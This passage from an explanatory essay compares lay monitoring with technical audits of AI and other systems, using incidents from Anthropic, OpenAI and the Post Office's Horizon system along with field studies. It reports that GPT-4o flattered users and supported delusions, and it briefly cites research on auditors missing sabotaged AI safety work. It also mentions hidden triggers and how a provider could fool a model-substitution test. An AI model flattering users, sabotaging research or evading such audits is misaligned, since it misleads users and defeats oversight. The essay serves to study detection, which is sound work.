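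The couriers could combine the two models. Three or four of them, paid for their time, would choose the claim and collect the records, and an outside analyst would calculate the result. Before the first screenshot arrives, both sides should sign an agreement that gives the union control of the data, requires the analyst to hand over the code with instructions for rerunning it, and allows the analyst to publish the result even if it shows no pay cut. The couriers should see the result in draft, early enough to point out, for example, that half the electric bikes were in for repair in the second week of March.

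## Judging the record on failures nobody intended

Shipt, Uber and Instacart had chosen the rules that workers and shoppers uncovered. A company has more reason to welcome reports of a failure it didn't intend. Users have helped the makers of AI systems find several failures that internal tests missed, but the published cases can't show how often users' complaints are right or how many failures users miss.

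### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic runs its Claude AI models on many servers, and software decides which server answers each request. On 5 August 2025 this software began sending some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for a forthcoming option to process much longer texts, and those servers gave worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August the company made a routine change to how it spread work among its servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests.

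Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose users dislike 10% of answers from the right servers and 30% of answers from the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests going astray, the share of disliked answers is

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30% = 10.16%

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 10.16%, the company would need about 555,000 rated answers from before the error and as many from after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the share would rise to 13.2%, and the company would need only about 1,600 answers from each period. If it instead compared answers to similar requests from the two kinds of server, it would need about 60 from each. Users couldn't make that comparison, because they couldn't see which server had answered them.

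Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the routing error began, because complaints had become frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change. The company deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished installing it everywhere on 18 September.

Anthropic had tested its systems with standard sets of problems, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it normally released changes to a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were describing, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty server could still produce a good final answer. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from freely reading conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback, so a user who submitted a bad answer gave investigators an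 example they might not otherwise have seen.

The investigation found three separate failures.

| Failure | What users could notice | When it was active |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation | 5 August to 4 September, and longer on some platforms |
| A wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in computer code | 25 August to 2 September |
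| An error in translating new code for the servers' chips, which could make the model discard the likeliest next word | Worse answers, at irregular times | Late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

Users' reports started the investigation, and their examples helped engineers isolate the causes. After Anthropic had withdrawn the new code from one model, reports about an older model, Opus 3, led it to withdraw the code there too. But users couldn't have worked out that there were three failures. Their reports seemed to contradict each other because once a request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too, so some people had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. A monitoring scheme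 that rejected reports other users couldn't reproduce would have rejected many correct ones.

People who complained in early August waited about five weeks for a public explanation. On 9 September, Anthropic named the models that had given worse answers and thanked users for their detailed reports (*Model output quality*, 2025). Nearly everything known about the causes comes from Anthropic, and users had no way to check that account or the company's denial that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

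### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code began again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected different people at different times.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits made Claude Code look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The change was a bad design decision rather than a software error, and the company had announced it inside the program. The 34 days therefore include the time users took to convince Anthropic that it had made the wrong choice, and don't measure how long anyone needed to detect a hidden fault.

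A software error followed on 26 March. Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it at every later step, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Engineers struggled to reproduce the error because it appeared only in sessions left idle and because two unrelated experiments interfered. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

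A better technical review might have caught this error before it was released to users. When Anthropic later gave the change and the related code to a newer model, Opus 4.7, the model found the bug, though the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

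Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but again had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation. It says that people who sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately made the fixes possible. After the 2025 failures, it had promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks of its live servers. The 2026 changes mostly concerned how Claude Code used the models, so better server checks might not have caught them.

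InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions, such as opening or changing a file. She found that the model had shifted from studying code before changing it to making changes first. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but her findings fit the three changes. Session files can't show what the company changed, but they let a user compare the model's behaviour before and after a date, much as the Shipt workers compared payments.

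The delay also damaged trust. Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. InfoQ reports that even after the fixes, one user said the instruction to write less was still there. Others complained that Claude Code passed tasks to a cheaper model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. A person working with the tool may notice a poor result, but one user pointed out that in an automated process, nobody may notice until three tasks later.

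### An update that flattered people

Users recognised a fault in ChatGPT much faster. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

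OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company knew something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday. The fault was probably easy to recognise because it appeared in ordinary conversation and reached so many people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The 2025 misrouting, by contrast, at first affected fewer than one request in 100. OpenAI also watched usage data and other internal signals over that weekend, so the quick response can't be attributed to users' complaints alone.

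The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, but none of them specifically measured flattery. The small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it anyway. OpenAI now calls that the wrong decision and says it will let such judgements block a release even when the numbers look good.

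That may be sensible, but hindsight makes the testers' warning look more reliable than anyone can show it was. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company knows their false-alarm rate.

OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. Similar approval from users then made the update look successful in the trial. Asking monitors whether they like an answer can therefore hide a fault they would report if asked whether the system was behaving differently from usual.

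### A switch that OpenAI intended

In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that the system sometimes passed a message to a different model from the one they had selected. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had already announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. But *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reports that on 27 September a social media investigation revealed that some messages were going to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI hadn't documented. The model's name appeared in technical data that accompanied the answers.

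Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day. In a statement quoted in Willison (2025), he confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder notes that the switch became obvious only when people asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* adds that users couldn't turn the switching off.

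Turley responded quickly to the discovery, but his statement didn't include the test's start date, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long the switching went unrecognised. It also didn't include any results from internal testing.

Users were right about the routing, but the system may have been working as OpenAI intended rather than failing. Lex argues that it switched models far too readily, based on 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. In one pair of exchanges, a plain request to condense a reply stayed with the selected model, while a similar request that also praised the chatbot and called it by a pet name went to the other model. A single pair can't show whether the praise, the name or something earlier in the conversation caused the switch. Lex was also openly critical of OpenAI, and 48 exchanges are weak evidence of what most users experienced.

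The model's name in the technical data was much better evidence than the tone of an answer. A company that wants users to report unexpected routing could display the model's name beside every answer, so they don't have to ask for it or search through data.

### Horizon and the postmasters who were right

British postmasters, who ran Post Office branches under contract, waited about 20 years for confirmation that their complaints about Horizon were right. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu, a technology company, supplied and the Post Office began installing in 1999. Bugs sometimes made it show that money was missing from a branch when none was. Horizon wasn't AI, but as in the other cases, users could see the system's faults only from the outside.

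The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found in the first volume of its report that postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered even earlier that the system could produce false losses. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless insisted that the data were always accurate. It held postmasters liable for the missing money and, from 2000 to 2013, used Horizon's figures to prosecute people in England and Wales. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

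Computer Weekly first reported some of the postmasters' suspicions in 2009, the year the postmasters formed a campaign group. About 555 of them took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat", according to the Law Gazette.

*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 kinds of problem and the years in which they occurred. One bug had effects from 2000 to 2010, and another from 2010 to 2015. Several of the 29 could not affect branch accounts, so the list does not show 29 causes of missing money.

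Postmasters could not easily prove what had happened. They could count the cash and see that it didn't match the screen, but a mismatch could also come from a typing mistake or a theft. According to *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, a briefing that the inquiry published as evidence, they couldn't record a dispute in Horizon and normally had to phone a helpline. They could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the record of keys pressed in a branch, but postmasters had no access to it. Fujitsu could also alter a branch's data without the postmaster's knowledge.

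Claude's users couldn't identify the causes of their problems either, but Anthropic eventually looked for them. The Post Office instead presumed the computer was right, so it treated a report of a false loss as an admission that money was missing.

This presumption makes any number of reports useless, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an organisation believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its system is producing false losses, and each independent complaint triples the odds. After seven complaints the odds are

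(1 ÷ 999) × 3⁷ = 2.19

or about 2.2 to 1, which is a 69% chance of a fault. If the organisation starts by assuming that the chance is zero, the answer is 0 × 3⁷ = 0, and a thousand more complaints won't change it. A deadline for answering reports wouldn't change it either, because the organisation could reply on time that the computer was right.

The Post Office's own records also contained evidence that its figures could be wrong. From 2006 it issued about 2,000 corrections to branch accounts each week, and according to the briefing, postmasters successfully challenged 23% of corrections. The briefing doesn't give the period or the kinds of correction behind that percentage, so the figure needs checking against the full judgment. Even a much smaller share would have been a reason to investigate before blaming a postmaster.

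The judge found the version of Horizon in use by 2019 far more robust than earlier versions, partly because from about 2017 the Post Office had been finding bugs in live use, fixing them and improving its monitoring. The inquiry has since heard evidence from Fujitsu and current postmasters that raises doubts about that version's reliability.

### Why these cases can't supply a hit rate

Most of these cases, like the examples of everyday algorithm auditing that Shen and colleagues collected, became well known because users turned out to be right. When complaints uncover no problem, a company has little reason to publish a long explanation, and few people would read it.

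Suppose users of AI products start 100 waves of complaints in a year, and 20 of them concern a real fault. Companies publish explanations of 10 of those 20 and of only 2 of the other 80. Anyone who collects the published cases will find that users were right in 10 out of 12, or 83%, although they were right in only 20% of all the waves.

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, are a rare published example of a less clear result. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that his team found no conclusive large fault that would explain a steady decline in quality, but did find several smaller problems, along with changes in behaviour that new features had encouraged. A user who complained that Codex was getting steadily worse may have been wrong about the decline but right about one of the small problems. Evaluators should decide whether such a complaint counts as a hit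 or a false alarm before they look at the results. The ChatGPT switching is also hard to classify, because users correctly detected something that OpenAI had done on purpose.

Faults that users missed are even harder to count. The 2025 misrouting affected fewer than one in 250,000 Sonnet 4 requests on Google's cloud service. Hardly anyone could have noticed it there, and Anthropic knows about it only because it could examine the routing. In December 2024 the company had also discovered that its software sometimes discarded the most likely next word under certain settings. In its account, the company doesn't mention whether any user had reported this.

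*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) avoids some of this selection by counting incidents in cloud services rather than collecting famous cases. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitoring found the rest. False alarms made up 6.6% of the reports from people and 11.0% of those from software.

These percentages show that companies can publish such data, but they don't measure how well users detect faults, partly because the people counted included engineers as well as customers. The 38.3% is a share of known incidents, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. It also doesn't show how many of the other incidents people would have caught without the software. The 6.6% is a share of reports, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Support staff may also have dismissed many mistaken complaints before anyone recorded them as incidents,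 which could explain why these reports look so much more accurate than the phishing reports in Lain and colleagues' study.

### What an operator would have to publish

An operator could supply both rates if it kept records of faults and complaints separately and then compared them.

| Record | What it should contain | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Every confirmed fault, however someone found it, with its start and end dates and the number of people exposed | To include faults that users missed |
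| Complaints | The date, product and description of each complaint, including those that led nowhere | To find out whether users reported a fault before the operator detected it |
| Outcomes | Confirmed fault, intended change, no fault found, or unresolved | To separate false alarms from disagreements and open cases |
| Normal use | The number of users and complaints in periods without a known fault | To calculate the false-alarm rate |
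| Seeded faults | The date and kind of each one, and how many exposed users reported it | To estimate how many real faults escape everyone |

Suppose an operator's staff confirm a fault in 12 weeks of a year, and complaints rise above an agreed level in nine of those weeks. They also rise above it in six of the 40 weeks without a known fault. Users then have a hit rate of 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and a false-alarm rate of 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

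Both figures assume that the 40 weeks were free of faults. If five of the quiet weeks contained a fault that neither staff nor users noticed, the hit rate was 9 ÷ 17, or 53%, and the false-alarm rate was 6 ÷ 35, or 17%. Better technical testing might find some of those faults, and seeded faults would show whether users tend to miss the same kinds.

The operator shouldn't be the only one to decide which complaints were right. An outside investigator could examine a random sample of cases the operator closed with "no fault found", and the operator could publish counts and dates without publishing anyone's conversations. Anthropic has released some of the necessary data for its 2025 failures, including start and end dates and the share of requests that went to the wrong servers. It hasn't published daily complaint counts from before and after 5 August, so outsiders can't tell how early complaints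 rose above the usual level.

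## Dividing the work between monitors and technical audits

To divide the work, an organiser needs experiments that test lay people and technical checks on the same faults. The closest is the 2018 trial by Heartfield and Loukas, in which 26 people reported attacks on their own computers for 45 days. As a group, they missed fewer than 10% of the attacks, while security products missed 81%.

### Users against security software

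The researchers staged 11 attacks that relied on deception. The attacks included a job offer with a link to a harmful file disguised as a PDF, a fake Amazon order confirmation, Facebook messages from strangers, and a USB stick that came by post with the logo of a service the recipient used. Participants knew they were supposed to report attacks, but not what kind to expect or when. Everyone received a £50 voucher, however many attacks they reported.

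The percentages are based on only 11 attacks. Participants reported all but one, so the group missed 9%. The researchers also tried the attacks on 24 products, including email services, web browsers and antivirus programs. The products recognised only the two phishing emails and missed the other nine attacks.

Individuals did much worse than the group. Nine of the 26 reported none of the attacks, and more than a third fell for the job offer. Of those who went on to see the disguised file, 88% downloaded it.

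The group's result also depended on who happened to encounter each attack. Most attacks had two steps, and only people who fell for the first saw the second. The detailed results suggest that just three people saw the attack nobody reported, a harmful link that looked like a Facebook video. Only one person seems to have reached a fake Facebook login page, and that person's report counts as a success for the whole group. If that person had missed it, the group's miss rate would have doubled to 18%.

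Participants also reported things that weren't part of the experiment. The paper gives a total of 40 such reports but lists 26 as right and 23 as wrong, which adds up to 49. Depending on which figure is incorrect, there were 14 to 23 false reports in 1,170 person-days, or about 1 to 2 per 100 person-days.

A security engineer with more than ten years' experience then used participants' screenshots and descriptions to judge the reports. The engineer classified 87% of the reports correctly, and 94% of those the engineer called attacks were attacks. The heating study also supported this division of work.

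The trial's design favoured people over the security products. Heartfield and Loukas chose attacks that work on human perception, and they wrote new ones that no product could recognise from a list of known threats. The products were also automatic filters on their default settings, which are very different from a technical audit. An auditor could have followed the link in the job offer, examined the file and looked up the company that supposedly sent the offer. The trial shows that staff can add a lot to ordinary security software when an attack tries to deceive them, but not that they would do better than an auditor.

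### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared ordinary people with auditors, although they were monitoring road projects for theft rather than AI systems. In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages on Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rock that never arrived or for wages that nobody received.

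Olken randomly chose which villages would get more monitoring. Some learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project; the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In a separate random draw, some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the team had to account for its spending. Others received the same invitations with an anonymous comment form attached.

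To measure theft without relying on either the auditors or the villagers, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears in normal construction. He then calculated

missing share ≈ ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated actual cost)

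If a village reported spending $8,800 on a road that the engineers valued at $6,900, the missing share would be about 24%, which was the average.

The table shows the results for the 477 villages where he could make this calculation for the road itself. The intervals follow from the standard errors he reports.

| Measure | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated effect, in percentage points (95% interval) |
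|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 (−17.1 to +0.1) |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.1 (−9.0 to +4.8) |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.2 (−8.1 to +3.7) |

The audits probably reduced theft, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts, the reduction was 9.1 points and unlikely to be due to chance. When he compared only villages in the same district and stage of the programme, the reduction for the road alone was 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

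The advantage of audits over invitations is even less certain. The two effects differ by about six points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the results favour audits but do not prove that they work better than participation.

The invitations brought about 15 more people to a typical meeting, an increase of roughly 40%. Missing wages then fell from 37% to 18% of reported wages, but missing materials didn't change, and materials were a much larger part of the budget. Olken suggests that people who had worked on the road came to defend their own pay. Nobody had the same personal reason to check the materials, because everyone benefits from a better road whether or not they help to monitor it. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out, because when village leaders distributed them, they could give them mainly to their supporters.

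Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as incomplete ledgers or missing receipts, and few proved theft. Some officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, though he may have hired them because he trusted them to work well.

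The audits still appear to have been worth their cost. J-PAL's summary, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, puts the cost at $500 per audit. Each audit added an average of $1,165 in labour and materials to the road and left the village $245 better off after all costs and transfers.

A later paper, *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009), examined how much villagers knew. Surveyors asked 3,691 adults how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the road. Their answers reflected the actual theft only weakly. A 10% increase in missing money raised the chance that a villager suspected any corruption by just 0.8%. Villagers could tell when a price was too high but not when a bill listed more rock than the road contained. The reported prices were about right, and practically all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Olken concludes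 that officials hid their theft where villagers were least able to see it, and that catching it takes specialist auditors.

More suspicion doesn't necessarily mean more faults. In the survey, people in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, but less money was missing there. Olken suggests this may be because they trusted each other less and so attended more of the meetings, which discouraged theft.

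Community monitoring may work better elsewhere. In Uganda, researchers gave communities information about their local health services and guidance on how to monitor them, and reported large improvements in health. Others later reanalyzed the same data and confirmed the figures, but that can't show whether a new project would succeed as well. Molina, Carella and colleagues systematically review the evidence on such projects in *Community monitoring interventions to curb corruption and increase access and quality*.

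### What the road projects suggest about AI

People are more likely to check something that affects them personally. A courier has good reason to recalculate her own pay, but less reason to spend an evening checking whether the app treats riders in another district fairly. An organiser who wants that checked should pay someone to do it.

People who want to hide something can also adapt to whoever is monitoring them. If a company knows that auditors check pay but not the order in which riders choose their shifts, it can punish a critic by making them choose last. Auditors should therefore vary what they test and keep part of their plan secret.

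The size of the effects doesn't carry over to AI monitoring, because Olken measured how much theft the monitoring prevented, not how many thefts it detected. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those only expecting a visit afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough. An announced audit could similarly discourage a manager from introducing an unfair rule, but software errors aren't deliberate, so someone has to find them.

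Software is also easier to change than a road, which engineers can dig up months later. A company can change a dispatch rule the day before an audit and change it back the day after. So the organiser should announce that audits will take place without giving the dates, and auditors should examine logs from the weeks before they arrived.

### Checking which AI model is answering

A clerk can't easily tell when an AI provider secretly switches to a cheaper model, but a specialist can detect the switch by statistically comparing many answers.

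Language models usually choose their words partly by chance. Asked the same question repeatedly, a model gives different answers, but some come up more often than others, and the frequencies differ between models. Suppose the auditor asks for a number from 1 to 10, and the right model answers 7 in 60% of cases while the cheaper one does so in 45%. A clerk who gets a 7 has learned almost nothing. The auditor can put the question many times to the provider and to a copy of the model that she trusts, and then compare how often each answers 7. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, she needs

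n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² = 170

answers from each, which a program can collect quickly. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the share of 7s drops to just 58.5%, and she needs about 17,000 answers from each. Varied questions with longer answers should reveal more per request.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% significance level would raise about 18 a year even if the provider never changed anything. At the 0.1% level it would raise about one every three years, but each test would need around 370 answers from each source instead of 170.

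A difference shows that something has changed, but not what. The provider may have added an instruction, altered a setting or compressed the model to save computing power. The auditor also needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. If the developer has published the model, she can run it herself. Otherwise she can only compare today's answers with answers she saved earlier, so she won't detect a substitution made before she started saving them.

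A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the number question and send it to the right model. Mixing in ordinary questions from the clerks' work makes this harder. The auditor can also use a sudden increase in the clerks' complaints about poor answers to decide when to run an extra test.

### What specialists miss

Technical checks also miss problems. Anthropic's tests missed the misrouted requests that users complained about in 2025, and New York's city officials overlooked most of the potential problems that state auditors found in companies' bias audits. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that specialist auditors often failed to recognise sabotaged research.

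Specialists can also lack the experience needed to recognise a harm. The practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed in 2022 gave this as one of their main reasons for involving users. They also had trouble summarising what users found, because a majority vote can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. For example, 47 couriers could outvote the three who use the app in Polish.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and noticed that they mostly showed disabled people as lonely, sad and in wheelchairs. No single picture is wrong, since some disabled people are sad and some use wheelchairs. A reviewer has to look at many pictures and know how much they leave out to see the problem.

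### Turning reports into repeatable tests

WeAudit is a tool that collects such observations in a form specialists can use. Users compare the pictures an AI system produces from two descriptions, look at what other people have found, and fill in a structured report. Other users can then discuss the report and try to verify it.

Before building the tool, the researchers watched 11 people search for harmful pictures. The participants often found problems by thinking about their own lives, such as places they had lived or jobs they knew well, but most did this only after someone suggested it. Examples of known problems helped people get started, but two participants looked only at the first few examples and tested little else. An organiser who trains couriers with examples should therefore also ask them what would look wrong on the streets they know best.

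In the main study, 45 people used WeAudit for three weeks to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ten practitioners who reviewed the results found the reports useful and could imagine using the tool in their own work. Nobody knows how many harmful patterns Stable Diffusion can produce, so the study can't show what share of them the participants found. The practitioners' approval is also weaker evidence than a record of faults that a company fixed after they were reported.

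Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) added AI agents to a similar process in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. They asked 71 people to make a shopping assistant fail, with and without the agents' help. One agent suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. With help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. Because these people were trying to cause failures, the 14.2% rate is weak evidence of how often someone would notice a fault while shopping.

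The agents' suggestions also shaped what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with few changes. If 20 people approve the same agent's verdict without checking it, a company that treats their reports as 20 independent judgements will be far too confident. A courier scheme that uses AI to draft reports should save what each courier wrote before seeing the draft.

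Park and colleagues also showed the results to four practitioners who work on making AI systems safe and fair. The practitioners wanted to know which areas people had tested and how reliable the agents were. They also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack to check that a fix had worked.

An organiser can have each confirmed report turned into a test for the same error. Suppose couriers report a detour, and an investigator finds that the map marks an open bridge as closed. An engineer can write a test that requests a route across the bridge and run it after every map update, so the couriers no longer have to watch for that error.

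The organiser can also compare the two sets of findings to estimate how many faults everyone missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have a mark. Suppose that in one year monitors find 12 faults and auditors, who haven't seen the monitors' reports, find 20. If six faults appear on both lists, the monitors found 30% of the auditors' faults. Assuming they also found 30% of all faults, the total is

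12 × 20 ÷ 6 = 40

Together the two groups found 26 different faults, so about 14 remain. The estimate will be too low if both groups find the same easy faults, and too high if each looks mainly where the other can't. It is also very rough because only six faults are on both lists, but it is better than assuming there are no others.

### A direct trial

No published trial appears to have tested lay monitors and technical auditors on the same AI faults. Researchers could run one with a delivery company that operates in ten cities. Over six months, a separate team would seed 12 harmless week-long faults in each city and leave the remaining weeks free of faults.

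A quarter of the faults would be sudden and visible, such as a position that jumps to another street. Another quarter would be visible but gradual. In the third kind, a randomly chosen group of couriers would get slightly fewer job offers, and the company would make up their lost pay. In the fourth kind, the app would secretly send meaningless data to a computer that the researchers control.

In each city, about 50 trained couriers would report anomalies during their normal work. One audit team would see only the system's outputs, and another would also see its logs. Each group would have the same budget, including the cost of investigating false alarms. A third audit team would receive both the couriers' reports and the logs, to test whether the combination works better than either alone. The people who seed the faults would have to hide any log entries that would reveal the seeding.

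Before the trial, the researchers should decide what counts as a detection. A report might count if it names the right kind of anomaly, in the right place, during the week of the fault. Judges should apply this rule without knowing who sent each report. The main results would be the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the time to detection for each kind of fault.

The trial needs many faults as well as many people. Suppose auditors catch 60% of the faults and monitors catch 40%, including 20% that both catch. Exactly one group then catches 60% of the faults (40% only the auditors, 20% only the monitors), and the hit rates differ by 20 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial needs about

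(1.96 × √0.6 + 0.84 × √(0.6 − 0.2²))² ÷ 0.2² = 115

faults, so 120 would be just enough for the overall comparison. Thirty faults of each kind would reveal only large differences within that kind.

Faults this frequent could keep couriers unusually alert, so the researchers could seed only one or two in a few additional cities to see whether couriers catch a smaller share. The faults would be harmless and nobody would be trying to avoid being caught, so the trial would measure detection but not how well monitoring deters attackers.

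### Choosing who does what

Until someone runs such a trial, an organiser has to divide the work using what each group can see. She also has to decide how often specialists should test. Frequent tests cost more, while infrequent ones leave faults undetected for longer. If a test always finds the fault, and faults begin at random times, a fault lasts half the interval between tests on average. The cheapest interval is then

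T = √(2 × cost of a test ÷ (faults per day × harm per day))

Suppose a test costs €500, a fault occurs twice a year, and each fault does €300 of harm a day. The best interval between tests is √(1,000 ÷ (2 ÷ 365 × 300)), or about 25 days. If the harm were €3,000 a day, it would be about 8 days. The organiser can test less often if couriers usually report the fault within a day or two, but should test more often if the test sometimes misses the fault.

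The table gives a suggested starting point for each kind of fault. The intervals are judgements, and an organiser should replace them once she knows her own costs and how often faults occur.

| Fault | Who detects it first | Who confirms it | How often to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong route or large location error | Couriers and restaurant staff | An analyst with dispatch logs and traffic data | Monthly and after each map update |
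| Small, gradual location error | Software that compares the phone's sensors | A specialist, after asking the courier to check her position at a distinctive junction | Continuously |
| Wrong pay for a job | A courier who knows the formula, or an automatic recalculation | Payroll staff, with the union able to check | Every payday |
| Unequal treatment of groups | An analyst with everyone's records | A second analyst, after couriers have commented on the draft | Every three months and after each rule change |
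| Substituted AI model | A specialist comparing many answers | Someone with access to the provider's logs | Weekly, and when complaints increase |
| Insulting or misleading output | Users who know the group or situation | A specialist who can reproduce it, together with people from that group | Before each new version |
| Secret data sharing | A specialist who analyses the app's traffic | A second specialist with access to the code and settings | Every three months and after major app updates |
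| Corrupted training data | Checks on the data's origin and content | A specialist who retrains the model without the suspect data | Before each training run |
| Hidden trigger | A specialist who inspects the code and model, though possibly nobody before it fires | A specialist who can activate it safely | Before each release |
| Deceptive message to staff | Staff, alongside automatic filters | A security engineer | Filters continuously, simulated messages every few months |

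Monitors and auditors will sometimes disagree. In the earlier example with 50 couriers, five reports in a week raised the chance of a fault to 50%. Suppose an auditor then finds nothing, using a test that detects 60% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. The chance of a fault is still

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

or 29%. If the test detected 95% of such faults, the chance would fall to about 5%. Before closing a case because of a clean audit, the organiser should therefore ask how often that test finds the kind of fault the couriers reported. If nobody knows, the auditor can try it on a few seeded faults first.
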